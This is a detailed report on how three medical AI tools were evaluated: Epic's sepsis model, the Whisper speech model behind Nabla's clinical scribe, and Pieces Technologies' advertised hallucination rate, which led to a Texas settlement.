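The sensitivity was therefore 33% (843 / 2,552), the specificity was 83% (29,775 / 35,903), and the positive predictive value was 12% (843 / 6,971). A clinician must check about 8 flagged patients (1 / 0.12) to find one case. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives 15 for a rule that alerts only once per patient, but Singh gave 8 for the same rule, which agrees with the counts. If clinicians instead re-examined a patient every time the score was above the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to make 109 checks to find one case. At a hospital where only 3% of stays involved sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean checking about 18 flagged patients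 for each case instead of 8.

A correct alert helps only if staff have not already acted. Of the 843 sepsis patients whom the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics, which the researchers defined as before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one patient for every 38 alerts. Among the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, 60% still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged roughly one in five of the patients who did not get timely antibiotics. The 183 patients were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, though some reports misstated this figure as the share of clinician-missed patients that the model found.

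Epic disputed the findings in a statement reproduced in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital needs to do before real use. It considered the threshold low, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and said doctors and nurses on a ward could use a higher one to get fewer false alarms. It also said that, in real time, the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

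The argument about the threshold is not very convincing. A threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan Medicine used it for its own alerts. Epic was right that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms. In the company's own results, which Aquino gives in *CAP Today*, the positive predictive value rose from 16% to 50% when the threshold went from 4% to 40%. But the model was already missing two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. It would also have left the AUC unchanged. Epic's point about the 183 patients is better, if a hospital has the staff to check 38 patients for each one.

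### What counted as sepsis, and when

Singh said that Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently, and he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), such as signs of inflammation together with organ damage.

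Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, later measured how much the model's performance depends on the definition of sepsis. They tested a newer version of Epic's model, applying three definitions to the same patients and scores. The AUC was 0.94 under criteria based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance criteria. Each definition was designed for a different purpose, so no single one is correct. A vendor can therefore quote an accurate figure from which a hospital learns little about how well the model identifies the patients it wants to catch.

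The timing of sepsis matters more for patients. When Epic developed the model, it defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers counted only scores from before the patient met their criteria for sepsis, but this can still give the model too much credit. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the score crosses the threshold at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 1:00. The model is credited with 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis 15 minutes before the score crossed the threshold.

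Kamran and colleagues tested for this problem, a form of leakage, on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They took four kinds of order as signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, which often builds up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy with three different cut-offs.

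| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than chance before doctors had started to act. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Jenna Wiens, who led the research, says she suspects that some of the data the model uses reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

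Part of the drop occurs because records contain less information early in a stay, which would handicap any model. The researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, as expected if it depended partly on orders. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence from about 146,000 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. The alerts caught 15% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

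Epic responded by citing patients' outcomes. In 2021 it told reporters that sepsis deaths had fallen by 7% at Yale after the model was introduced. For Prisma Health in South Carolina, it reported a fall of 4% in one statement and 22% in another, which could both be right if the first was in percentage points. Lower mortality would matter far more than a poor AUC, but Prisma's study compared patients before and after the hospitals turned on the alerts. Dutta and colleagues note that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff looking harder for sepsis find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no one's treatment improves.

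### Differences between hospitals

The first two Michigan studies came from a large academic centre with many very sick patients, and the model did better in some other places. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that tried to find out why, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A likely reason is that very sick patients already have abnormal readings, so sepsis stands out less.

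The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. The explanation is tentative because nine hospitals are too few to separate three factors that tend to occur together. However, a larger share of the alerts will be false where sepsis is rare.

### Payments for adoption

In July 2021, a month after the Michigan study, STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems as much as $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. The payments came through an "honor roll" programme, started in 2017, in which hospitals could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if they began using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises the investigation.

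Epic replied that it did not charge for the sepsis model and that the programme was voluntary. It confirmed that hospitals in the programme had to have a sepsis prediction model, but said they could use another vendor's or build their own.

STAT's reporting shows that Epic rewarded adoption with money and that a sepsis model was among the requirements. It does not show that Epic paid any hospital specifically for using Epic's own sepsis model, or that any hospital would have rejected the model without the payment. Still, the requirement probably favoured Epic's model, which was free and already in the software, over a rival that a hospital would have to buy and connect. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, objected that Epic boasted of its adoption rates while paying for adoption, and that it had not published how it calculated the payments.

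STAT, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, concluded that Epic's business goals and its wish to stay dominant in the market conflicted with the need for independent review. That reading is reasonable, but Epic's motive differed from IBM's. Epic earned nothing directly from a free model. Its likely gain was a more attractive records platform, since even a tool that works badly can help sell a platform by appearing on its feature list. Singh gave Epic credit for letting other developers run their models in its software, but argued that a company that controls the app store and also makes its own apps should face more scrutiny.

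### The redesigned model

Epic replaced the model in late 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic advised hospitals to train the new model on their own data before using it on patients. It also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. These changes address the main criticisms of the first version. The new model uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it.

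*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the second version, which followed live use at four health systems, including Michigan's. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at three Boston-area hospitals, without training the model on local data. All three studies used the Sepsis-3 definition and reported results at a sensitivity of about 60%.

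| Study | Encounters | Trained locally | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one. Wong and colleagues compared the two on the same patients at four health systems, and the new version performed better at every site. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic reported AUCs for the new version of 0.83 to 0.86 in one set of tests and 0.84 to 0.88 in another, which are close to what outsiders found.

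The new model also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues also reported no significant loss, but their AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. That drop is sizeable, so the two studies don't quite agree. The silent trial has the advantage that its alerts could not influence care. In live use, an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert can help produce the diagnosis it appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues considered this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch.

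The results still varied widely between health systems. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. The model also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

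False alarms remain the main practical problem. The figures in the table treat each stay as a single prediction, but staff see repeated scores. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance because patients without sepsis often go home within hours, leaving little time for a false alarm, and because it does not count early false alarms in patients who develop sepsis later.

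Wong and colleagues recommend temporarily silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm blocked a later correct one. A hospital would need to test its silencing rule as carefully as the model.

The new definition of onset may also be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before that point, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms. Doctors reading a case description for a study may act sooner than they would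 on a busy ward, so the real gap is probably smaller. Even so, a model's warning can come hours before the patient meets the formal definition, when a good doctor already suspects sepsis.

Nobody has yet shown that the second version saves lives, and neither of the two largest studies was designed to test this. In August 2025, nearly three years after the redesign, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health-care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new model and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

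## OpenAI's Whisper in medical note-taking

OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper ended up in hospitals even though OpenAI recommended against using it in high-risk settings, whereas Epic built its sepsis model for hospitals and encouraged them to use it. Whisper is much more general-purpose than the sepsis model or Watson for Oncology, since it transcribes speech on any subject in dozens of languages. OpenAI released it in September 2022 as a free download for developers to build into their own products. In its launch post, OpenAI said it hoped developers would add voice features to "a much wider set of applications".

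Whisper cuts a recording into 30-second chunks and turns each into a chart of its sound frequencies over time. It then writes the transcript piece by piece, predicting each from the sound and the text so far. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Hugging Face's *Whisper*, a download page that reproduces much of OpenAI's documentation, warns that the output may include text nobody spoke. OpenAI suggests this happens because the model predicts the next likely word while also transcribing the audio.

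In the same documentation, OpenAI recommends against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where errors can have serious results. It also urges developers to test the model thoroughly in their own field before deploying it. But OpenAI acknowledged that once a model is public, nobody can restrict it to the intended uses. The warning is vague about medicine, so a company selling a note-taking tool can argue that its product only records decisions, although the next doctor to treat the patient may rely on the note.

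### Nabla's adapted version

Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, sells an AI scribe that transcribes a consultation and then uses a language model to draft the clinical note from the transcript. According to Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023), the company chose Whisper because none of the speech services it tested handled medical vocabulary well, and because adapting an existing model let it benefit from training on a vast amount of audio. Nabla trained Whisper further on about 1,300 hours of English and French recordings, in training runs that took a day and a half.

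Nabla measured the result partly with a medical term error rate:

error rate = 1 − (medical terms transcribed correctly / medical terms spoken)

In English the rate fell from 26.7% for the original Whisper to 19.6% for the adapted model, and in French from 27.2% to 13.4%. The best commercial rival, Microsoft's Azure, scored 21.9% in English and 26.0% in French. This was an improvement, but the adapted model still got about one English term in five wrong. The test used short sentences dictated by Nabla's employees, not consultations. The formula counts only the terms that were spoken, so a model could invent a drug in every sentence without raising its error rate. Nabla also measured the general word error rate, which does penalise added words, but it used everyday sentences for that test.

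In October 2024 the Associated Press published an investigation into Whisper, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's Whisper-based tool, which Nabla estimated had transcribed 7 million medical visits. These figures exclude other vendors such as Hint Health, which had also added Whisper to its app for doctors (Fox, *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*).

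### How researchers caught the invented text

The main evidence in the investigation came from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewees talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group.

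Comparing every transcript with the audio by hand would have taken a long time, so the researchers ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tends to change between runs, while correctly transcribed speech stays the same. They then checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than a human transcript. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

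The checks confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some segments had them in both runs, so 312 transcripts were affected. The researchers classed 38% of these as harmful because they contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes (19%), made-up names, relationships or health conditions (13%), or false signs of authority such as a web address (8%). Some fell into more than one group. The true rate was probably higher, since the method misses any invented sentence that was identical in both runs.

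Because the segments were short, a rate of 1.4% meant about one affected transcript for every 15 minutes of audio (312 from two passes through 40 hours). That helps explain the findings of a University of Michigan researcher, who told the Associated Press that he had found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected.

### Pauses and background noise

The researchers suspected that Whisper invents text during pauses, when it has only background noise to transcribe. Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. On average, 41% of an aphasia segment contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% of a control segment. After the researchers accounted for age, education and other traits, segments with a larger share of non-speech were more likely to contain hallucinations.

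The effect was modest by the study's estimate, in which increasing the share of non-speech in the audio from 15% to 41% raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. The aphasia segments were also about twice as long as the others, which gave Whisper more opportunity to make errors. Per hour of audio, the control group had more affected segments (5.6, against 4.0 for people with aphasia). The study is therefore better evidence that Whisper invents text than that it does so more often for people with aphasia.

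Later experiments support the explanation more directly. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) tested Whisper on recordings that contained no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of these recordings. Consultations have many pauses in speech, for example while a doctor listens to a patient's chest or types.

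Koenecke and colleagues did not test Whisper on medical consultations, and they used the standard 2023 model, not Nabla's version. OpenAI also improved the model. When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations, and they found one new case in a random sample of 250 segments. The Associated Press story is not fully independent of the study, because Hilke Schellmann co-wrote both, but its reporters also interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers, many of whom had encountered hallucinations in their own work.

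### What OpenAI and Nabla replied

OpenAI told Fox that it took the issue seriously and was working to reduce hallucinations. It said its policies prohibit some high-stakes uses by customers who run Whisper on its servers, and that the documentation for the downloadable model recommends against high-risk uses. OpenAI can cut off a customer who breaks its policies, but it cannot cut off a company that has downloaded the model.

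Nabla replied in more detail in *How Nabla uses Whisper*, where Raison and Humeau wrote that the company had spent three years and $5 million on its speech model and had trained it on 7,000 hours of medical consultations. The software splits each draft note into individual facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and the patient's other information. Professional medical scribes evaluate every new version, and the doctor is told to review each note. Raison and Humeau wrote that after 9 million consultations, users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue.

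Two days later Nabla (2024) published a test of its own model on the 187 segments where an older version of Whisper had failed. Three rounds of human review found no hallucinations. This is good evidence that the adapted model had lost some of Whisper's known faults, and it would be unfair to apply the 1.4% figure to Nabla's product. But Nabla's conclusion that its model was "immune" to the problems in the study goes too far, because a different model may fail on different segments. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller firms also had no hallucinations on these segments, and OpenAI's updated Whisper hallucinated on only 12. A random sample of real consultations would have been a much better test.

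### Notes without a recording

Nabla could not easily run that test on past visits because its tool deleted the audio by default. Martin Raison, the company's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that the tool did so for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Nabla's automated fact check cannot replace the recording, because it can catch errors that arise between the transcript and the note but not errors in the transcript itself. Suppose Whisper fills a pause with a sentence about an antibiotic that nobody mentioned, and the language model copies the drug into the note. The check finds the drug in the transcript and accepts it. Whisper did once invent a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics", according to Burke and Schellmann. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*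 describes the risk of another transcript error, attributing words to the wrong speaker, so that a doctor's question becomes a patient's statement.

The only remaining check is the doctor's memory. Raison and Humeau pointed out that the doctor who reviews the note was in the room a short time before, and remembers the visit as well as if writing the note from scratch. Doctors can readily catch absurd errors from memory, but plausible ones are harder to notice. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors describe how Epic's scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch for "plant care". *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of an "upper right canine" that became an "upper left canine", which could lead a dentist to pull the wrong tooth. Nabla's monitoring relies on doctors' edits and complaints, so it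 also misses the errors that doctors don't notice.

There is a serious case for deleting recordings of medical visits, which are very sensitive. Nabla said that its clinicians overwhelmingly felt storing them all would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told the Associated Press that she had refused to let a health network share audio of her child's appointment with technology companies. Nabla lets clinicians store the audio of single visits if their employer allows it and the patient consents, but the visits they choose may not be typical. A clinic could instead ask a random sample of patients for consent, compare the notes with the audio and then delete the audio. If the notes from 1,000 such visits contained no invented text, the true share of notes with invented text would very probably be below 0.3%.

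### Who should have tested it

OpenAI, Nabla and the clinics each had a reason to leave some of the testing to someone else. OpenAI had advised against high-risk uses and told developers to test the model in their own field. Nabla tested its version but also relied on doctors to correct the notes. The clinics were buying a finished product whose workings they could not inspect. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI’s transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said*, Kellie Owens said that health systems have very little control over tools they did not build, but that they should still monitor them. Vardit Ravitsky, president of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, said it was unclear both legally and ethically who is responsible when such a tool causes harm.

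Nabla should have borne most of the burden of testing. It chose the medical use, earned money from it and was the only one of the three with both the adapted model and a large collection of medical audio. The EU's AI Act applies similar logic to companies that repurpose a general system for a high-risk use. OpenAI could not have tested Whisper for every use, but it could have measured how often the model invents text during silence, a fault that affects users in every field, and published the figure with its warning.

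Clinics could reasonably have been asked to check a sample of notes, but many would struggle to do more. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a medical group that tried a scribe reports that the proprietary technology was difficult to validate independently. The group relied on its own clinicians to audit random notes. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note, since it infrequently hallucinated or omitted information.

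OpenAI had a weaker commercial motive with Whisper than IBM had with Watson. It gave Whisper away and earned money only from customers who ran it on OpenAI's servers. Nabla had a clearer incentive, because a free model and a day and a half of training gave it the core of a medical product, while a proper clinical study would have taken months.

### Newer models and clinical tests

The first randomised trial of Nabla's scribe began on 4 November 2024, nine days after the Associated Press story. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to two months with Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of writing notes. Doctors with access to Nabla used it in about 7,000 visits. Their average time per note fell by 41 seconds, compared with 18 seconds in the control group. Burnout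 scores improved slightly with both tools.

Doctors in the trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. Most were omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, and there was one mild safety event. This is reassuring about gross fabrications, which doctors would probably have noticed. But the accuracy ratings came from surveys of the doctors, not from comparing notes with recordings, so the trial could not measure how many errors the doctors missed.

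Tests of general speech models on health-related audio have continued to find invented text. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic* (2025) reports a test of several models on the speech of older Dutch adults. The researchers published ten of the worst transcripts. Five were hallucinations, and two of those were probably phrases from the video captions in Whisper's training data. The orthodontic study also found a few hallucinations in Whisper's output. *WER is Unaware* (2025) argues that the usual measure, word error rate, is a poor guide to clinical risk because it counts harmless and dangerous errors equally.

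Nabla has continued to develop its own speech models. In July 2026 it launched a dictation app for Mac computers that processes speech on the device and sends no audio to a server (Nabla, 2026). The company said it had rebuilt its speech software for the app, but did not say whether the models still derive from Whisper.

OpenAI released more accurate successors to Whisper in 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces next-generation audio models to power voice agents*, and again in 2026. It has also become less cautious about medicine. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) listed healthcare among the uses for a new live model, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, but reported no tests on medical audio. Two months later, OpenAI introduced GPT-Transcribe, which lets developers supply a list of words to expect, such as medicine names. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to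 GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises developers to check that the model does not insert listed words that nobody said.

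## Pieces Technologies and the advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies, a company based near Dallas, advertised an error rate for text that hospital staff were already using, whereas Nabla tested its speech model on short dictated sentences and on recordings where an older version of Whisper had failed. Pieces' software reads a hospital patient's record and drafts a "working summary" of about 100 words. Doctors, nurses and case managers use the summaries for tasks such as handing over patients and planning discharges, according to the company's *Pieces AI solution integrated within Children's Health pediatric inpatient clinical operations* (2023). The company claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of fewer than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced an agreement with the company over that claim.

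Pieces's software is only partly a general-purpose product, because the company designed it for hospitals. But the company used general language models and offered the same kind of summary in fields as different as organ transplantation, childbirth and child psychiatry.

In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than 1 million summaries in seven months, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. Its contracts guaranteed a low rate, through a checking programme that the company ran itself. Three months later, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems*, the company was advertising a rate below 0.001% (1 in 100,000), a hundred times lower than the August figure.

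The software may have improved that much, since the chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, had said in August that the error rate was falling rapidly. But the August announcement also gave the rate as "<.001", which as a proportion is 0.1%, so a misplaced percent sign would also explain the lower figure. The company later stood by that figure, which makes a mistake less likely. In both announcements, the company left "severe" undefined and did not say how many summaries had been checked.

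### The rule of three

Suppose that a proportion p of all summaries contain a severe hallucination, and that reviewers check n summaries chosen at random. The chance that they find no severe hallucination is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

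Doctors at Stanford's hospitals piloted an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, and Stanford (2026) described the results as showing that the summaries were safe. Of 100 summaries with detailed safety feedback, none seemed likely to cause severe harm or death, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). By the rule of three, finding no such cases in a sample this small supports only the claim that they occur in fewer than 3% of summaries, or about 1 in 33.

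To support its August 2023 claim, Pieces would have needed about 3,000 checked summaries with no severe hallucinations. The later claim would have required about 300,000. If the reviewers found one severe hallucination, they would need about 474,000 summaries to support the later claim, and if they found two, about 630,000. Even a product with half the advertised rate would have only a 22% chance of producing no severe hallucinations in 300,000 summaries.

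By November 2023, Pieces had produced more than 2 million summaries, which was enough for such a test. Paying doctors to read 300,000 of them would have been harder. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study in which a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to check one AI summary. At that pace, checking 300,000 would take 460,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work for one person.

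A single rate for the whole product could also hide a higher error rate on one ward. If 1% of the 300,000 summaries came from newborn intensive care, the sample would include 3,000 from that unit. Finding no errors in those 3,000 would support a rate below 0.1% for that unit, a limit a hundred times higher than the advertised one.

### An AI filter before the doctor

Pieces did not have doctors read every summary in its sample. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picks summaries at random and a second AI model compares them with the medical record. If this model suspects a severe hallucination, a physician reviews the summary and corrects any error. The doctors therefore see only what the filter flags, and the rate they measure depends on how much it catches:

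measured rate = true rate × filter's sensitivity × doctors' sensitivity

If the filter caught one severe hallucination in ten and the doctors recognised all of those, a measured rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean a true rate of 1 in 10,000. The two models may also make the same mistakes, such as misreading the same abbreviation.

An automated filter could still make the claim practical to test. The company could plant severe errors in 300 summaries and count how many the filter caught. If it caught all 300, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1%, provided that the planted errors resembled real ones. Pieces could then run the filter on 300,000 summaries and have doctors read the ones it flagged. The company could therefore have supported the advertised rate, but a buyer would need to see the test of the filter as well as the final number.

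### Severe errors and omissions

Clinicians also have to agree on what counts as a severe hallucination. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports on doctors' use of AI summaries in a live record system. One summary changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". That one wrong word could lead a doctor to consider an operation too early. A reviewer who looks for invented diagnoses might not count the error, since the patient did have the disease.

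Reviewers don't always call false statements "hallucinations". In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 errors in AI summaries of simulated records and labelled only one a hallucination. Test design can also raise the hallucination count. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists 15 hallucinations in which the model filled in words that were blacked out in the original notes, an error that staff using complete records would not encounter.

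A hallucination rate also leaves out omissions. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy may contain no false statement, but a doctor who relies on it could give the patient a dangerous drug. Doctors in the live-record study reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Abridge, another company that sells AI note-taking software, rates the severity of unsupported claims in a note as major, moderate or minimal, but the scale does not cover omissions.

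### A published measurement

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error. The researchers had GPT-4, a general OpenAI model, write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, changing the instructions or the steps in the process. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

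The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of them as major. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), with 286 major omissions. Hallucinations were more likely to be major, but omissions made up 77% of all major errors (286 of 370), so a vendor that reported only hallucinations would have left out most of the errors that could affect care.

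These figures are not directly comparable with the Pieces rate.

| | Pieces | Asgari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise a hospital patient's record | Write a note from a mock consultation |
| Unit counted | Summaries | Sentences |
| Who checked | An AI filter, then a doctor if it flagged the summary | Two doctors for every note |
| What was tested | A product with built-in safeguards | 18 experimental set-ups |
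| Omissions | Not in the advertised rate | Reported separately |
| Result | Severe hallucinations: fewer than 1 per 100,000 | All hallucinations: 1.47%; all omissions: 3.45% |

Counting by note removes one of these differences. Across all 18 experiments, there was about one major hallucination for every five notes. That average mixes good set-ups with bad ones and includes one experiment that used notes written by clinicians. With the same model, one set-up produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while another, with better instructions, produced one.

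One in 25 is still 4,000 per 100,000. Pieces may have had better software, and *CREOLA*, from TORTUS, the company where Asgari and colleagues worked, points out that models have improved since the test. But a difference of several thousandfold is hard to attribute to software alone. A narrower definition of "severe", or errors that the filter missed, probably explains much of it.

Asgari and colleagues also drew some conclusions that their sample was too small to support. They reported that one set-up had eliminated major omissions, but they had tested it on only 25 notes, so by the rule of three the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%. They had also repeatedly adjusted their instructions to the model using mock consultations, so the best results might not hold for new patients. They concluded that their best set-ups made fewer errors than doctors had in an earlier study. In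 their own comparison, though, doctors' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

Other research has not established a standard hallucination rate against which to judge a vendor's claims. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of this kind, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the studies tested a model on outside data, and only one analysed the risks to patients.

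### The agreement with Texas

The state acted under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. Device regulation depends largely on a product's intended use, but this law applies to misleading claims about almost anything a company sells. A disclaimer that software is not a medical device therefore does not excuse a false accuracy figure. Businesses with assets of $25 million or more generally cannot sue under the law as consumers, according to Hendershot Cowart's *Defending Against DTPA Claims*, but the attorney general can act. A large hospital in that position could still try to enforce its contract, though it would first have to detect the errors.

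In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the Texas Attorney General's Office stated that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving patients' data to Pieces in real time. It said its investigation had found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". According to the company's spokesperson, the investigation consisted of an interview and extensive documents on how Pieces classified errors and calculated its rates. The office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about its methods, and its announcement included no error rate of its own.

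The agreement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises to do certain things without admitting that it broke the law. Pieces accepted these terms for five years, although it could ask to end them after one:

- If it advertises a measure of its AI's accuracy, it must disclose what the measure means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor support the claim.
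- It must not mislead customers about the accuracy of its products or how it tests them.
- It must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients, and about potentially harmful uses.

The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, sets out these duties in more detail. Pieces paid nothing, although the law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

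Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. No court ruled on that question. A district court must approve such an assurance, but under *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58* (Texas Public Law), the assurance is not an admission of a violation. However, a later breach of it counts as initial evidence that the company has broken the law.

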